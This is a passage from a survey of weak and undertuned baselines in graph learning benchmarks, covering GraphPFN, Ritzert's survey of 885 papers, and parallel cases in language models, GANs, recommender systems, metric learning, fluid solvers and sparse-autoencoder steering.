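The network is a transformer with restricted attention. Context rows attend to one another, and query rows attend only to context rows, so no test row influences the prediction for another. Müller and colleagues, who introduced PFNs in 2022, showed that this training makes the network approximate

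$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D)\; d\theta$$

Here $D$ is the set of labelled rows, $x$ is a new row, $y$ is its label and $\theta$ is the unknown process that produced the dataset. The formula averages the predictions of all possible processes, weighted by how well each fits the labelled rows.

Suppose the prior has two equally common processes. In the first, the label equals a yes-or-no feature 90% of the time, and in the second it is the opposite 90% of the time. Observing one labelled row with feature "yes" and label "yes" raises the probability of the first process from 0.5 to 0.9. A new row with feature "yes" then has label "yes" with probability 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. A PFN trained on this prior learns to output about 0.82 from that one labelled row, without any change to its weights.

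### How GraphPFN uses the edges

There are two ways to apply a PFN to a graph. G2T-FM and TAG turn the graph into a table by adding columns to each node's features, such as averages over its neighbours, and dropping the edges. They then run a tabular PFN on the result. *GraphPFN* (Eremeev, Platonov and colleagues, 2025) instead puts message passing inside the PFN itself.

GraphPFN starts from LimiX, a PFN for tables that keeps a separate vector for every pair of features in each row. Each LimiX block lets the features within a row exchange information, then lets the rows exchange information about each feature. Eremeev and colleagues added a third exchange at the end of each block, in which a node attends only to its neighbours in the graph. Labelled and unlabelled nodes both send and receive information in this step, as in a GCN. They froze LimiX's weights and trained only the new layers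 on 1.6 million synthetic graphs, which took about 36 hours on eight graphics cards.

The synthetic graphs combine several random graphs with communities of densely linked nodes, then add nodes with few links, which attach mostly to well-connected ones. A random neural network generates the features and labels. The share of its units that use information from a node's neighbours varies across datasets from none to all, in steps of a tenth. GraphPFN therefore trains both on graphs whose edges carry no information about the labels and on graphs where the edges are essential, which might help it avoid the overfitting to useless edges that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found in ordinary networks.

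The added layer is attention restricted to neighbours, so GraphPFN is a message-passing network. Its design owes little to the search for better layers reported in the earlier result tables. When Eremeev and colleagues replaced the pretrained graph layers with randomly initialised ones and then fine-tuned the model, its performance dropped substantially, which suggests that the synthetic training is an important source of its strength.

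### Nine foundation models on ten datasets

Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues (2026), in *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction*, compared nine foundation models with tuned graph networks on the ten GraphLand datasets that have fewer than a million nodes. The models trained on 10% of the nodes. The baselines were GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and a local graph transformer, in which nodes attend only to their neighbours. Each came in two versions, one from the 2023 study that exposed the duplicates in Squirrel and Chameleon and one from Luo and colleagues. The options included normalization for every baseline and some form of residual connection for most. Platonov and colleagues tuned each version with 100 TPE trials per dataset, searching over one to ten layers and vector lengths from 96 to 768. When a foundation model allowed fine-tuning, they tried ten learning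 rates and left the other settings as published.

The six foundation models that are not PFNs ran only on the four classification datasets, and on each one the best of them scored 10 to 42 points below the weakest of the eight graph networks. The PFN-based models did much better. The next table compares GraphPFN with the best of the eight networks on each dataset. The scores are accuracy for hm-categories, average precision (which rewards ranking the positive nodes first) for the next three datasets, and $R^2$, the share of variance explained, for the rest, all multiplied by 100.

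| Dataset | What the model predicts | Best tuned graph network | GraphPFN without fine-tuning | GraphPFN fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hm-categories | category of a clothing product | 73.5 | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| tolokers-2 | whether an online worker received a ban | 58.9 | 61.3 | 62.8 |
| city-reviews | whether a reviewer is fraudulent | 78.5 | 80.3 | 80.9 |
| artnet-exp | whether an artist posts explicit work | 49.4 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
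| hm-prices | price of a clothing product | 75.4 | 77.9 | 81.1 |
| avazu-ctr | how often a device's user clicks on adverts | 32.4 | 31.6 | 35.1 |
| city-roads-M | traffic speed, smaller road network | 60.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 |
| city-roads-L | traffic speed, larger road network | 55.3 | 58.5 | 64.1 |
| twitch-views | views of a streamer | 78.0 | 73.2 | 79.0 |
| artnet-views | views of an artist | 58.9 | 62.8 | 65.4 |

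Fine-tuned GraphPFN came first on all ten datasets, beating the best graph network by 1.0 to 8.8 points. Without any training on the dataset, it still beat the best network on seven. Fine-tuned G2T-FM, which receives the graph only as extra columns, beat the best network on eight.

GraphPFN's win is more convincing than most in the earlier result tables. Extra tuning cannot explain it, because GraphPFN had ten trials per dataset and the graph networks had 800 in total. Taking the best of the eight networks by test score also favours the networks. The lead is smallest on twitch-views, where it is still about seven times the standard deviation over runs.

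### Possible biases in GraphPFN's favour

All four researchers who ran the evaluation also helped develop GraphPFN and G2T-FM, and three of them built GraphLand. Eremeev and colleagues tracked GraphPFN's test scores on GraphLand datasets throughout pretraining, but they state that they used the scores only for later analysis, not to choose a version of the model. Although the training data were synthetic, people who know a benchmark well may still design a prior that suits it.

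The GraphPFN paper also tuned the four classic architectures, so its baselines can be compared with those in the second paper. GraphPFN's scores are identical in both papers on the eight GraphLand datasets they share, so only the baselines changed. GraphPFN's average lead over the best network fell from 5.9 points in the first paper to 4.1 in the second, and on twitch-views it fell from 3.5 to 1.0. Better baselines shrank the published gain, as they have elsewhere, but most of the average lead remained.

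A second asymmetry is that GraphPFN averages its predictions over ten passes with different random choices, while each graph network makes a single prediction. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained GATs would probably have improved their results too. With one pass, fine-tuned GraphPFN lost up to 1.3 points but still beat the best graph network on all eight datasets where Platonov and colleagues tested this.

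The later comparison of eight graph networks left out the decision trees that GraphLand had found strong. In the GraphPFN paper, trees with neighbour averages scored 61.2 on city-roads-M, higher than any of the eight networks, so the best graph network isn't the strongest simple baseline on that dataset. GraphPFN scored well above the trees too.

The test also does not suit every foundation model equally. *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models, including three that lost in the GraphLand comparison, in the setting they were designed for, where a model receives only a few labelled examples per class, drawn afresh 50 times. Even in GraphLand's smallest dataset, 10% of the nodes is more than 1,000 labels, which is plenty for training a network from scratch. The GraphLand results rule out these three models as replacements for a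 tuned network when labels are that plentiful, but leave open whether they could replace one when there are only five labels per class.

### The cost of tuning

Platonov and colleagues published running times for six of the datasets, measured on Nvidia A100 cards. The 100 trials for each of the eight graph networks took about 1,000 card-hours in total. Tuning only the strongest network, the GAT from the 2023 code, took about 95 hours, close to the 91 hours needed to find GraphPFN's learning rate. GraphPFN beat that GAT on every dataset, so its advantage holds even when both get about the same computing time for tuning. Pretraining GraphPFN took roughly 290 more card-hours, on top of the training of LimiX, but its developers only had to do this once.

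The comparison changes when the model goes into use:

| | GAT, tolokers-2 | GraphPFN, tolokers-2 | GAT, hm-prices | GraphPFN, hm-prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tuning runs | 3.2 hours | 40 minutes | 58 hours | 32 hours |
| One training run | 2.2 minutes | 3.8 minutes | 37 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| One set of predictions | 0.05 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.18 seconds | 2.5 minutes |

For hm-prices, the GAT predicts about 800 times faster than GraphPFN. GraphPFN makes ten passes instead of one, which accounts for a factor of ten, and most of the rest comes from keeping a vector for every feature of every node. GraphPFN also needs more memory. Fine-tuning it on city-reviews took 147 gigabytes, more than fits on one card, compared with 18 for the GAT. None of the nine foundation models could process GraphLand's four largest datasets. Platonov and colleagues note that companies usually care most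 about prediction time, since an application may need an answer almost immediately. A fraud detector that must respond within a second could use the tuned GAT on any of these datasets, but not GraphPFN.

The running times also suggest that two of the searches were in practice much smaller than the nominal 100 trials. On hm-prices, Luo and colleagues' version of GAT finished 100 trials in 2.5 hours, or 1.5 minutes per trial, although its best setting took 21 minutes to train and used 79 of the card's 80 gigabytes. Many of the larger networks probably ran out of memory, and the remaining trials may have been too few or their networks too small. This GAT scored 67.2, while the 2023 version scored 75.4. The version of the local transformer in the same code shows the same pattern, which is visible only in the running times.

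### GraphBench and later comparisons

*GraphBench* takes the tuning of baselines out of each researcher's hands by supplying scripts for it, along with fixed splits and metrics. Its 38 datasets cover social networks, circuit design, combinatorial optimization and weather. The baselines include models that ignore the edges, the GNN+ versions of classic networks and a graph transformer. These are some of the errors, with lower scores better:

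| Task | MLP without edges | GIN | GIN+ | Graph transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the largest set of unlinked nodes | 1.583 | 0.491 | 0.021 | 4.112 |
| Efficiency of power converters with 5 components | not tested | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Efficiency of power converters with 10 components | not tested | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

The transformer was clearly better than the classic networks on circuits with seven or ten components. On the optimization task, its error was almost 200 times that of GIN+ and larger than that of a model without edges, with a standard deviation of 2.4. On another set of random graphs, its error was 9.6 with a standard deviation of 15.3. These results suggest that some training runs failed, so they are poor evidence about what attention can do, even though the scripts gave every model a standard search.

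Some papers on newer foundation models reuse published baseline scores. *Learning Posterior Predictive Distributions for Node Classification from Synthetic Graph Priors* (2026) presents NodePFN, which has the highest average accuracy across 23 datasets, 71.3%, but the paper takes its GCN and GAT scores from an earlier paper wherever that paper has them. *The Universal Classifier for Graph Learning* (2026) also uses published baseline results. Its model beats the best reported graph networks on most datasets, with hm-categories as the exception. *LoGIC* (2026) aims to reduce the computing resources PFNs need by selecting a limited set of labelled nodes as context for each prediction, and tests this on a GraphLand dataset with 1.6 million nodes. Podstawski also lists NodeGround, a 2026 benchmark by Lee and colleagues that compares foundation models with tuned graph networks on its own splits.

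The closest thing to a second test of GraphPFN is in *To Learn is to Wander* (2026), which introduces another foundation model, Wander. Over 26 graphs, Wander averaged 68.2% accuracy and GraphPFN 66.6%, both without training on the target graph, while a GCN trained on each graph averaged 60.6%. The paper describes this GCN as strongly tuned, with a grid search over learning rate, normalization, dropout and residual connections, but does not list the number of layers. On Roman-Empire the GCN scored 79.6%, almost 12 points below the nine-layer GCN of Luo and colleagues, though the scores are comparable only if both used the dataset's predefined splits. Closing that gap would raise the GCN's average by less than half a point, so the foundation models would stay ahead unless the search had missed as much on many of the other graphs.

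## What surveys of published result tables show

The retuning studies found baseline scores that were too low, but each covers only a few models and datasets. In 2026, Ritzert, who had also worked on the 2023 rerun of the long-range datasets, collected the tables from 885 peer-reviewed papers to find out how often they contain such scores. A year earlier, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues had made a similar complaint in *Position*, based on a few cases they examined closely, including a baseline they retuned themselves.

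### Reading 885 papers with language models

Ritzert started from a few well-known papers and followed their citations in both directions. He kept conference papers with public source files, because a program reads tables more reliably from source code than from a PDF. Language models then did most of the work:

1. One model receives a paper's title and abstract and decides whether it is about graph learning.
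2. A second model, Gemma 4, receives the introduction, the experiments and an outline of each table, and identifies which table holds the results for which dataset.
3. For each dataset, the same model copies every method's score and standard deviation, leaving out ablations.
4. The program rejects results whose task, metric or split explicitly differs from the usual one for that dataset.

By 15 October 2026 this had produced 27,723 results on 111 datasets.

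Copying the numbers was easy. Ritzert ran six language models on the same ten papers, and only 30 of 16,298 pairwise comparisons between their values differed by more than rounding, excluding one chemistry dataset that had problems with units. Deciding which results to include was harder. When he checked ten papers by hand, 99.2% of the extracted results were correct, but the program had found only 63.9% of the results it should have. It missed most of the others because it wrongly rejected them as incompatible.

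Ritzert calculated the 99.2% after removing rows he knew to be incompatible, so it leaves out an important kind of error, such as comparing correctly copied scores that come from different test sets.

### How often a better score was on record

For each published score, Ritzert looked for a significantly better score for the same method on the same dataset in another paper. His test depends on what the two papers report. The last column gives the smallest gap that counts if the standard deviation is 0.7 points over four runs:

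| Standard deviations available | Rule | Smallest gap that counts |
|---|---|---|
| For both scores | Welch's t-test, which allows unequal spreads, at the 5% level | 1.2 points |
| For one score | The other score lies outside the 95% confidence interval of the mean | 1.1 points |
| For neither | Any difference counts | none |

When he could not find the number of runs, he assumed four. This is cautious if the researchers did more, since with ten runs each the 1.2 points would shrink to 0.7. The main results were:

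| Finding | Share | Counted over |
|---|---|---|
| At least one score had a significantly better value on record at publication | 67.1% | papers analysed |
| A score had a significantly better value on record at publication | 16.8% | comparable results |
| The same, including values published later | 24.8% | comparable results |
| The better value closes at least half the distance to the best known score | 38.5% | results with a better value |

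The share of papers with at least one out-of-date baseline score depends heavily on how many baseline scores each paper contains. If each score independently had a 16.8% chance of being out of date, a paper with six of them would have a 67% chance of including at least one out-of-date score. The share of individual scores that are out of date, about one in six, is therefore a better measure of the problem.

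The last row shows how much of a method's gap to the best method comes from a poor score in the paper. For each method, Ritzert takes the gap between the paper's score and the method's best score on record, and divides it by the gap between the paper's score and the best score for any method. On Peptides-struct, GCN's original error was 0.350, its retuned error is 0.246, and the lowest error in the comparison of 14 datasets was 0.242. The ratio is 0.104/0.108, or 96%, so almost all of the newer models' apparent lead over that GCN came from its poor original score.

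However, the ratio can also be large when the gap is small. If one paper lists GCN at 82.0% on Cora, another lists it at 82.3%, and the best method scores 82.5%, the ratio is 60% even though the two GCN values differ by only 0.3 points. The 38.5% covers only results with a better value on record, so it amounts to between 6% and 10% of all comparable results, depending on whether later values count.

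The rates vary by dataset. On Actor, a heterophilous graph, 29.6% of results had a better value elsewhere. Rates were lower for the Open Graph Benchmark (OGB), the collection that includes ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-products. OGB has a public leaderboard, which makes good baseline scores easy to find, and its maintainers ask submitters to list the hyperparameter values they tried. Rates were also lower on the long-range datasets, but the better value closed at least half the distance in 75.0% of cases there, compared with 26.2% on citation networks.

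### Why the best score on record can mislead

The best score on record is the highest of many, so some of it is luck. Suppose eleven groups run the same GCN equally well and their scores differ only by chance. If one group compares its score with the best of the other ten, that best score will be significantly better at the 5% level about 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% if there were only one other group. Chance could therefore explain a good part of the 16.8%, though not gaps as large as GCN's on Peptides-struct.

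Missing standard deviations also cause false alarms. If only one paper reports a spread, the test treats the other score as exact. The false alarm rate is then about 11% instead of 5% when both scores are averages of four equally noisy runs. If neither paper reports a spread, 81.5% and 81.6% count as significantly different. About a fifth of recent papers omit standard deviations, down from more than 60% in 2017. In the reproductions in *Reproducibility and Geometric Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2024), GraphSAGE's original results appeared to come from a single run. Ritzert also doesn't correct for the number of tests, though Da Costa and Modenesi do in *GraphNetz*.

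The highest score may also come from the most lenient protocol. Errica and colleagues found that GIN's original paper reported validation accuracy, which is usually higher than test accuracy. If that score is the highest on record for GIN, every later paper that measures GIN properly seems to have a weak baseline. Ritzert's program rejects only explicit mismatches, so it can miss others. Luo and colleagues' 85.1% for GCN on Cora apparently comes from a new split, so a careful paper that reports 81.9% on the standard split would seem to have a baseline more than 3 points too low.

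Matching methods by name creates a similar problem. Ritzert maps "GCN", "GCN\*" and "GCN (tuned)" to one method and otherwise trusts researchers to rename a network when they change it substantially. He leaves open whether a GCN may have skip connections (also called residual connections). On Roman-Empire, the tuned nine-layer GCN and the plain two-layer one are 32 points apart, so a correctly run plain GCN could be counted as a neglected baseline. This may partly explain why Ritzert found drastically low baselines in 45% of tables for Amazon-Ratings, a dataset on which added components matter.

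Other errors make the problem look smaller than it is. The program misses about a third of the results, so it misses some of the better scores. It also can't flag a baseline that nobody has tuned well, because there is no better score to find. The effect of copying is harder to judge, because a single low score can count as out of date in every paper that repeats it. That overstates the number of badly run experiments but fairly counts the misleading comparisons that readers see.

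### Old datasets and divided leaderboards

Ritzert also counted which datasets papers use. Of the 2025 conference papers that used at least one of five groups of benchmarks, 42.4% used the old heterophilous datasets, such as Texas and Squirrel, making them the second most used group despite their tiny test sets and duplicated pages. This figure includes papers that also report results on the newer Roman-Empire dataset, so the share that relies on the old datasets alone must be smaller. Use of the TU datasets, a collection of small graph-classification tasks that includes ENZYMES and MUTAG, has fallen.

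In Ritzert's comparison with graph-free networks, the MLP was ahead in 57.3% of papers on Cornell. The comparison ignores publication dates, so a graph network from 2020 can be ranked below an MLP from 2026. Ritzert's defence is that MLPs are an established baseline. The comparison is a reasonable way to judge whether the dataset needs a graph, but it is unfair as a criticism of the 2020 paper, whose authors could not have known the later MLP score.

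Message-passing networks lead on 47.2% of datasets with at least five papers, and transformers, including hybrids, lead on 39.1%. These shares have hardly changed in two years. Message-passing networks are ahead on node-level tasks, 52.8% to 30.0%, and transformers are slightly ahead on graph-level tasks. The methods that lead on the remaining datasets include language models and traditional methods such as decision trees, which still do well on molecules.

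Each dataset counts once, and methods tied for first place split the credit equally. If twelve message-passing networks and four transformers tie, message passing gets three quarters of the credit for that dataset. The percentages therefore depend partly on how many networks of each kind researchers have published. They rule out the claim that transformers have generally overtaken message passing, but an 8-point difference is weak evidence that message passing is better.

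### Falling scores on ENZYMES

In *Position*, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues plot published accuracies on ENZYMES over about twelve years. The Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, an older method that compares graphs by counting patterns around their nodes, scored about 52%. Early message-passing networks, even simple ones based on GCN, often exceeded 60%. In papers from 2023 and 2024, similar networks often scored much lower, sometimes under 30%.

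Part of the change comes from how papers split the data. Older papers usually divided it into ten parts with the same class proportions and tested on each in turn, while newer ones often use repeated random splits with 10% of the graphs for testing, which gives noisier results. But noise alone would not lower the average. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to poor hyperparameters, citing a 2024 paper that trained for only 100 epochs, too few for such a small dataset.

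Compared with a baseline that scores 30%, a new method that scores 45% seems to be a large improvement, although it is worse than the kernel. It is also worse than the graph-free baseline of Errica and colleagues, which reached 65.2%. A paper can give this false impression even if it trains all its models with the same procedure.

The plot draws on only six publications, and two of the three recent ones propose ways to rewire a graph's edges. The decline may therefore be specific to rewiring research, where researchers copied one another's set-up, and the plot cannot show how common it is elsewhere. Ritzert's survey covers far more papers but explains individual cases less well.

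### A GINE with six times as many weights

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also retuned a baseline for PCQM4Mv2, a large dataset of small molecules on which models predict an energy gap between electron orbitals. Papers on graph transformers usually cite GCN and GINE scores from a 2021 competition. The errors, with lower values better, are:

| Model | Error | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, 2021 | 0.1379 | 2.0 million |
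| GINE, 2021 | 0.1195 | 3.8 million |
| GINE, retuned | 0.0913 | 22.7 million |
| GINE, retuned, with random-walk encoding | 0.0898 | 22.7 million |
| TokenGT (transformer) | 0.0910 | 48.5 million |
| GRPE (transformer) | 0.0890 | 46.2 million |
| Graphormer (transformer) | 0.0864 | 48.3 million |
| GPS (transformer with message passing) | 0.0858 | 19.4 million |
| ET (transformer) | 0.0832 | 16.8 million |

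The new GINE has 20 layers. Its learning rate, dropout rate and weight decay were chosen from a grid of 18 combinations, and the search took under 200 hours on Nvidia H100 graphics cards. Because papers compare models on the official validation set, 10,000 training graphs were held out for tuning instead.

Retuning closed 82% of the gap between the old GINE and the best transformer in the table, by Ritzert's measure. But even with the encoding, the retuned GINE beat only one of the five transformers, and its error was 8% higher than the best transformer's. The transformers kept their published settings, and Bechler-Speicher and colleagues say that retuning might improve them too. The result is good evidence that the 2021 scores were a poor baseline, but the gain is not due to hyperparameter search alone, because the new model also differs from the old in size, activation function and normalization.

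Their test of whether molecules need their graphs is less convincing. On three OGB datasets, they replaced each molecule's bonds with a Cayley graph, a fixed pattern of links unrelated to the chemistry. They report that this matched or beat the real bonds in five of nine comparisons, but the average score was higher in only three, and with three seeds the standard deviations reached 12.4 points. Their best network on ogbg-molhiv scored 69.7, while Luo and colleagues' improved GatedGCN reached 80.4, so their networks may have failed to use bond information that a better-configured network would use.

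### Which parts a baseline may have

The clearest published disagreement with *Position* concerns what belongs in a classic network. It goes back to the 2023 comparison on five new heterophilous datasets, in which Platonov and colleagues gave extra MLPs only to the standard networks. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues called that comparison less meaningful. They removed these MLPs, replaced the activation function, and dropped the linear layers at the start and end, while keeping the published hyperparameters. The table sets their accuracies beside those of Gaur and Sharma's plain two-layer networks:

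| Network and dataset | Parts removed | Gaur and Sharma's plain network | Published in 2023 with the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Roman-Empire | 44.4 | 59.3 | 73.7 |
| GraphSAGE, Roman-Empire | 80.8 | 83.7 | 85.7 |
| GAT, Roman-Empire | 51.1 | 59.5 | 80.9 |
| GCN, Amazon-Ratings | 44.3 | 51.7 | 48.7 |

The extra parts clearly matter on Roman-Empire, but the first column exaggerates their effect because its plain networks used hyperparameters suited to networks with those parts. Gaur and Sharma got better results from plain networks in all four cases, so the first column's baselines were weak, even though they come from work that criticizes weak baselines.

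In 2026, Platonov and colleagues defended adding residual connections and normalization to classic networks. Like Luo and colleagues, they call these parts standard in deep learning. They add that newer models usually have them, so testing a GCN without them underestimates what classic networks can do. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues seem to accept this elsewhere, since their own retuned GINE has normalization, residual connections and larger MLPs, which they call minor adjustments. Their objection holds for the 2023 comparison with specialised networks, but not for comparisons with a transformer that already has these parts.

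The limit on model size that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues propose is also hard to apply. They want evaluation protocols to fix a limit so that models have similar capacity, but they also write that the older limit of 500,000 weights "makes little sense in modern deep learning". A limit at the size of the 2021 GINE would have excluded their retuned GINE.

### Proposed remedies

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues recommend that every new benchmark include a well-tuned baseline that ignores the edges, so that readers can see how much the graph adds. They also propose a competition with hidden test sets. The hidden sets would prevent researchers from choosing settings on test data, and the competition would help with unequal tuning if supporters of an older network could tune and enter it themselves. A living leaderboard like Ritzert's doesn't require anyone to run a competition, but it can only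 include experiments that people have already run.

They would also like researchers to train one model on many datasets, which would leave less room to tune it to each one. In their first attempt, which used a single seed, a graph transformer trained on three datasets at once did better on a malware task than one trained on that task alone (88.9% against 81.9%) but much worse on the other two.

Some of the same researchers were more optimistic about the field in a February 2025 discussion. In *Community Takes on the Future of Graph Learning*, Frasca, Graziani and colleagues point out that graph neural networks already help with traffic prediction in Google Maps, recommendations at Pinterest and the search for antibiotics. They agree that researchers have spent too much effort on artificial benchmarks such as ZINC. Bechler-Speicher adds that practitioners often fall back on GCN or GIN, get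 disappointing results and conclude that graph networks don't work. These applications are good evidence that graph networks are useful, but they don't show whether the newer architectures in the result tables improve on the older ones.

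## The same pattern in other areas of machine learning

Researchers were reporting weak baselines in language modelling and image generation by 2017, a year before the first large rerun of graph networks, and they still report them for methods applied to today's large language models. Some of these studies also measure what most graph studies do not, such as how much of a retuned baseline's gain comes from techniques developed after the baseline.

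### LSTMs and GANs

Before transformers became dominant, most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a vector forward from each word to the next. The standard design was the LSTM, from 1997. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared it with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which was found by automated search. All the networks had the same limit on their number of weights. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, dropout rates and a few other settings, running about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs.

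The scores below are perplexities for networks with about 24 million weights. A perplexity of 60 means the model's average uncertainty about the next word is the same as for a choice among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Network | Best earlier score, Penn Treebank | Retuned, Penn Treebank | Retuned, Wikitext-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
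| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM went from last to first. New seeds changed the perplexity by only about 0.4, so the LSTM's lead over the RHN is clear, and even its smaller lead over NAS on Penn Treebank is probably real. The new search improved the RHN by 3 points and the LSTM by almost 11. Melis and colleagues think this is because the RHN's inventors had already tuned it while developing it. They also say that a grid with five values for each of six hyperparameters would need nearly 8,000 trials to come close to the tuner's result. The correct number is 5⁶, or 15,625, which strengthens their point that a grid search would not have been enough.

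The retuned scores could still be improved. In *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019), Melis and coauthors proposed a variant of the LSTM and tuned the plain LSTM with the same tuner. *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (2022) retrained the variant with a changed set-up, including many more passes through the data, and improved the score of a network with 96 million weights by 4 to 5%. By then this was mostly of historical interest, because transformers had replaced LSTMs in the leading language models.

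A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven kinds of GAN on four image datasets. They used the same architecture for every GAN, tried 100 random settings of each on each dataset, and retrained the best setting 50 times. They concluded that most GANs reach similar scores with enough tuning and that none consistently beat NS GAN, one of the two original versions. Image generation has since largely moved on to diffusion models.

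The variants' scores differ more than this suggests. They are measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. A later design, WGAN, had a lower average than NS GAN on all four datasets. Its lead was negligible on the handwritten digits of MNIST (6.7 against 6.8) but large on the CelebA photographs of faces (41.3 against 55.0). Another variant, WGAN GP, was the best GAN on CelebA, with 30.0, and the worst on MNIST. The data support the claim that no variant wins on every dataset, but not that the variants are equal.

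### Baselines that papers inherit

In recommender systems and metric learning, weak baselines spread from one paper to the next. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (a title Lv and colleagues reused for their graph study), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural recommendation methods and could reproduce only seven. Six of the seven did not consistently beat simple methods, each tuned with 35 trials.

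One of the simple methods, ItemKNN, recommends items similar to those a user already has. The similarity of items $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{r_i \cdot r_j}{\lVert r_i\rVert\,\lVert r_j\rVert + h}$$

where $r_i$ marks the users who chose item $i$. Suppose two obscure films have one viewer each, the same person. With $h = 0$ their similarity is 1, the maximum. Two popular films with 100 viewers each, 50 of them shared, get only 0.5. If $h = 10$, the obscure pair falls to 0.09 and the popular pair to 0.45, which is much more sensible. The paper on one neural method, CMN, had used ItemKNN without $h$. After tuning, ItemKNN or another simple method beat CMN on every measure on all three datasets. On one of them, the best method was simply to recommend the most popular items to everyone.

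Another method, SpectralCF, beat every baseline by a wide margin on the data split its inventors published. On new random splits of the same film ratings, it found 18.4% of the hidden items, about as many as recommending the most popular films (18.5%), while the best simple method found 29.1%. The published test set had a much more uneven mix of popular and unpopular films than a random split would produce.

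The comparison favoured the simple methods slightly, because SpectralCF was the only neural method whose settings were also tuned again. This probably made little difference, since the other six neural methods ran on their original datasets with the settings their inventors had recommended. Mult-VAE did beat the simple baselines, by 10 to 20%. Its lead over a tuned linear model from 2011 was smaller, and on one common measure it was almost zero (0.3756 against 0.3745). An extended version of the study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), reported that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

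Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search. Papers in the field had reported accuracy more than double that of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper whose code used only half as many pairs of images as there were images in a batch, so a batch of 32 used 16 of the 496 possible pairs. The code also set an important hyperparameter of the triplet loss, another old objective, to 1, although values near 0.1 work best. Most later papers copied the resulting scores.

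Musgrave and colleagues gave every loss 50 rounds of tuning with cross-validation and then ten training runs. These are three of the 14 methods, with the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour shows the same class:

| Loss | Year | CUB200 (birds) | Cars196 | Online products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |

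The paper describes the trend from 2006 to 2019 as relatively flat. This holds for the bird dataset, where the contrastive loss ranked first among the 14 methods. On the other two datasets, ArcFace beat the contrastive loss by more than 3 points, with confidence intervals of at most ±0.5. So there was progress, but far less than in the published tables. ArcFace came from face recognition, and metric learning papers had consistently left it out of their comparisons.

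### Neural solvers for fluid equations

A baseline can be weak for reasons other than unequal tuning. Engineers solve the equations of fluid flow with numerical solvers that divide space into a grid, and a coarser grid gives a faster but less accurate answer. Many papers claim that a neural network gives the answer faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers making this claim and checked them for two faults. The first was comparing a less accurate network with a very accurate solver, which could run faster on a coarser grid. The second was choosing an inefficient solver. Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) had at least one of these faults.

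McGreivy and Hakim also reran ten of the comparisons with better solvers, and in seven the solver beat the network. One of those seven papers had claimed that its network was 24 times faster than a solver, but the network was about ten times slower than the better solver. In the other three comparisons the network was still faster, but by less than claimed. The most cited paper, for example, claimed a speed-up of up to 1,000 times over a solver on a 64 × 64 grid, but its network was only 7 times faster than a more efficient method on a 7 × 7 grid. The ten papers were not a random sample, because McGreivy and Hakim concentrated on highly cited papers about simple problems.

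They also tested for selective reporting. Researchers widely accept that physics-informed neural networks, another way to solve the same equations, are slower than standard solvers. In a random sample of 60 papers on these networks, 8% compared the networks' speed with a standard solver's in the abstract, against 80% of the 76 papers that claimed a faster network. Researchers apparently report speed when it favours the new method and leave it out otherwise, so published results would look too good even if every baseline were fair. The study covers only fluid-related equations, and two people judged which solvers were good enough.

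### Steering language models

Sparse autoencoders are the most contested recent case. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to represent each of a language model's internal vectors as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Some of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening one while the model generates text can steer the output towards that concept.

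Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this with 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma models. Another language model rated every text from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. Wu and colleagues tuned each method separately. The strength of the steering, for example, came from five instructions, and five others supplied the score. The averages were:

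| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training small matrices added to the model) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (Wu and colleagues' own steering method) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |

Difference in means takes the average internal vector over texts with the concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and adds the result to the model's vectors. Researchers had put much effort into sparse autoencoders, so it was embarrassing that such a simple method beat them. But Wu and colleagues themselves attributed part of the poor result to the features' labels, which an automatic procedure had assigned. A feature with the wrong label steers towards the wrong concept and scores near zero, even if it steers well towards the concept it actually represents.

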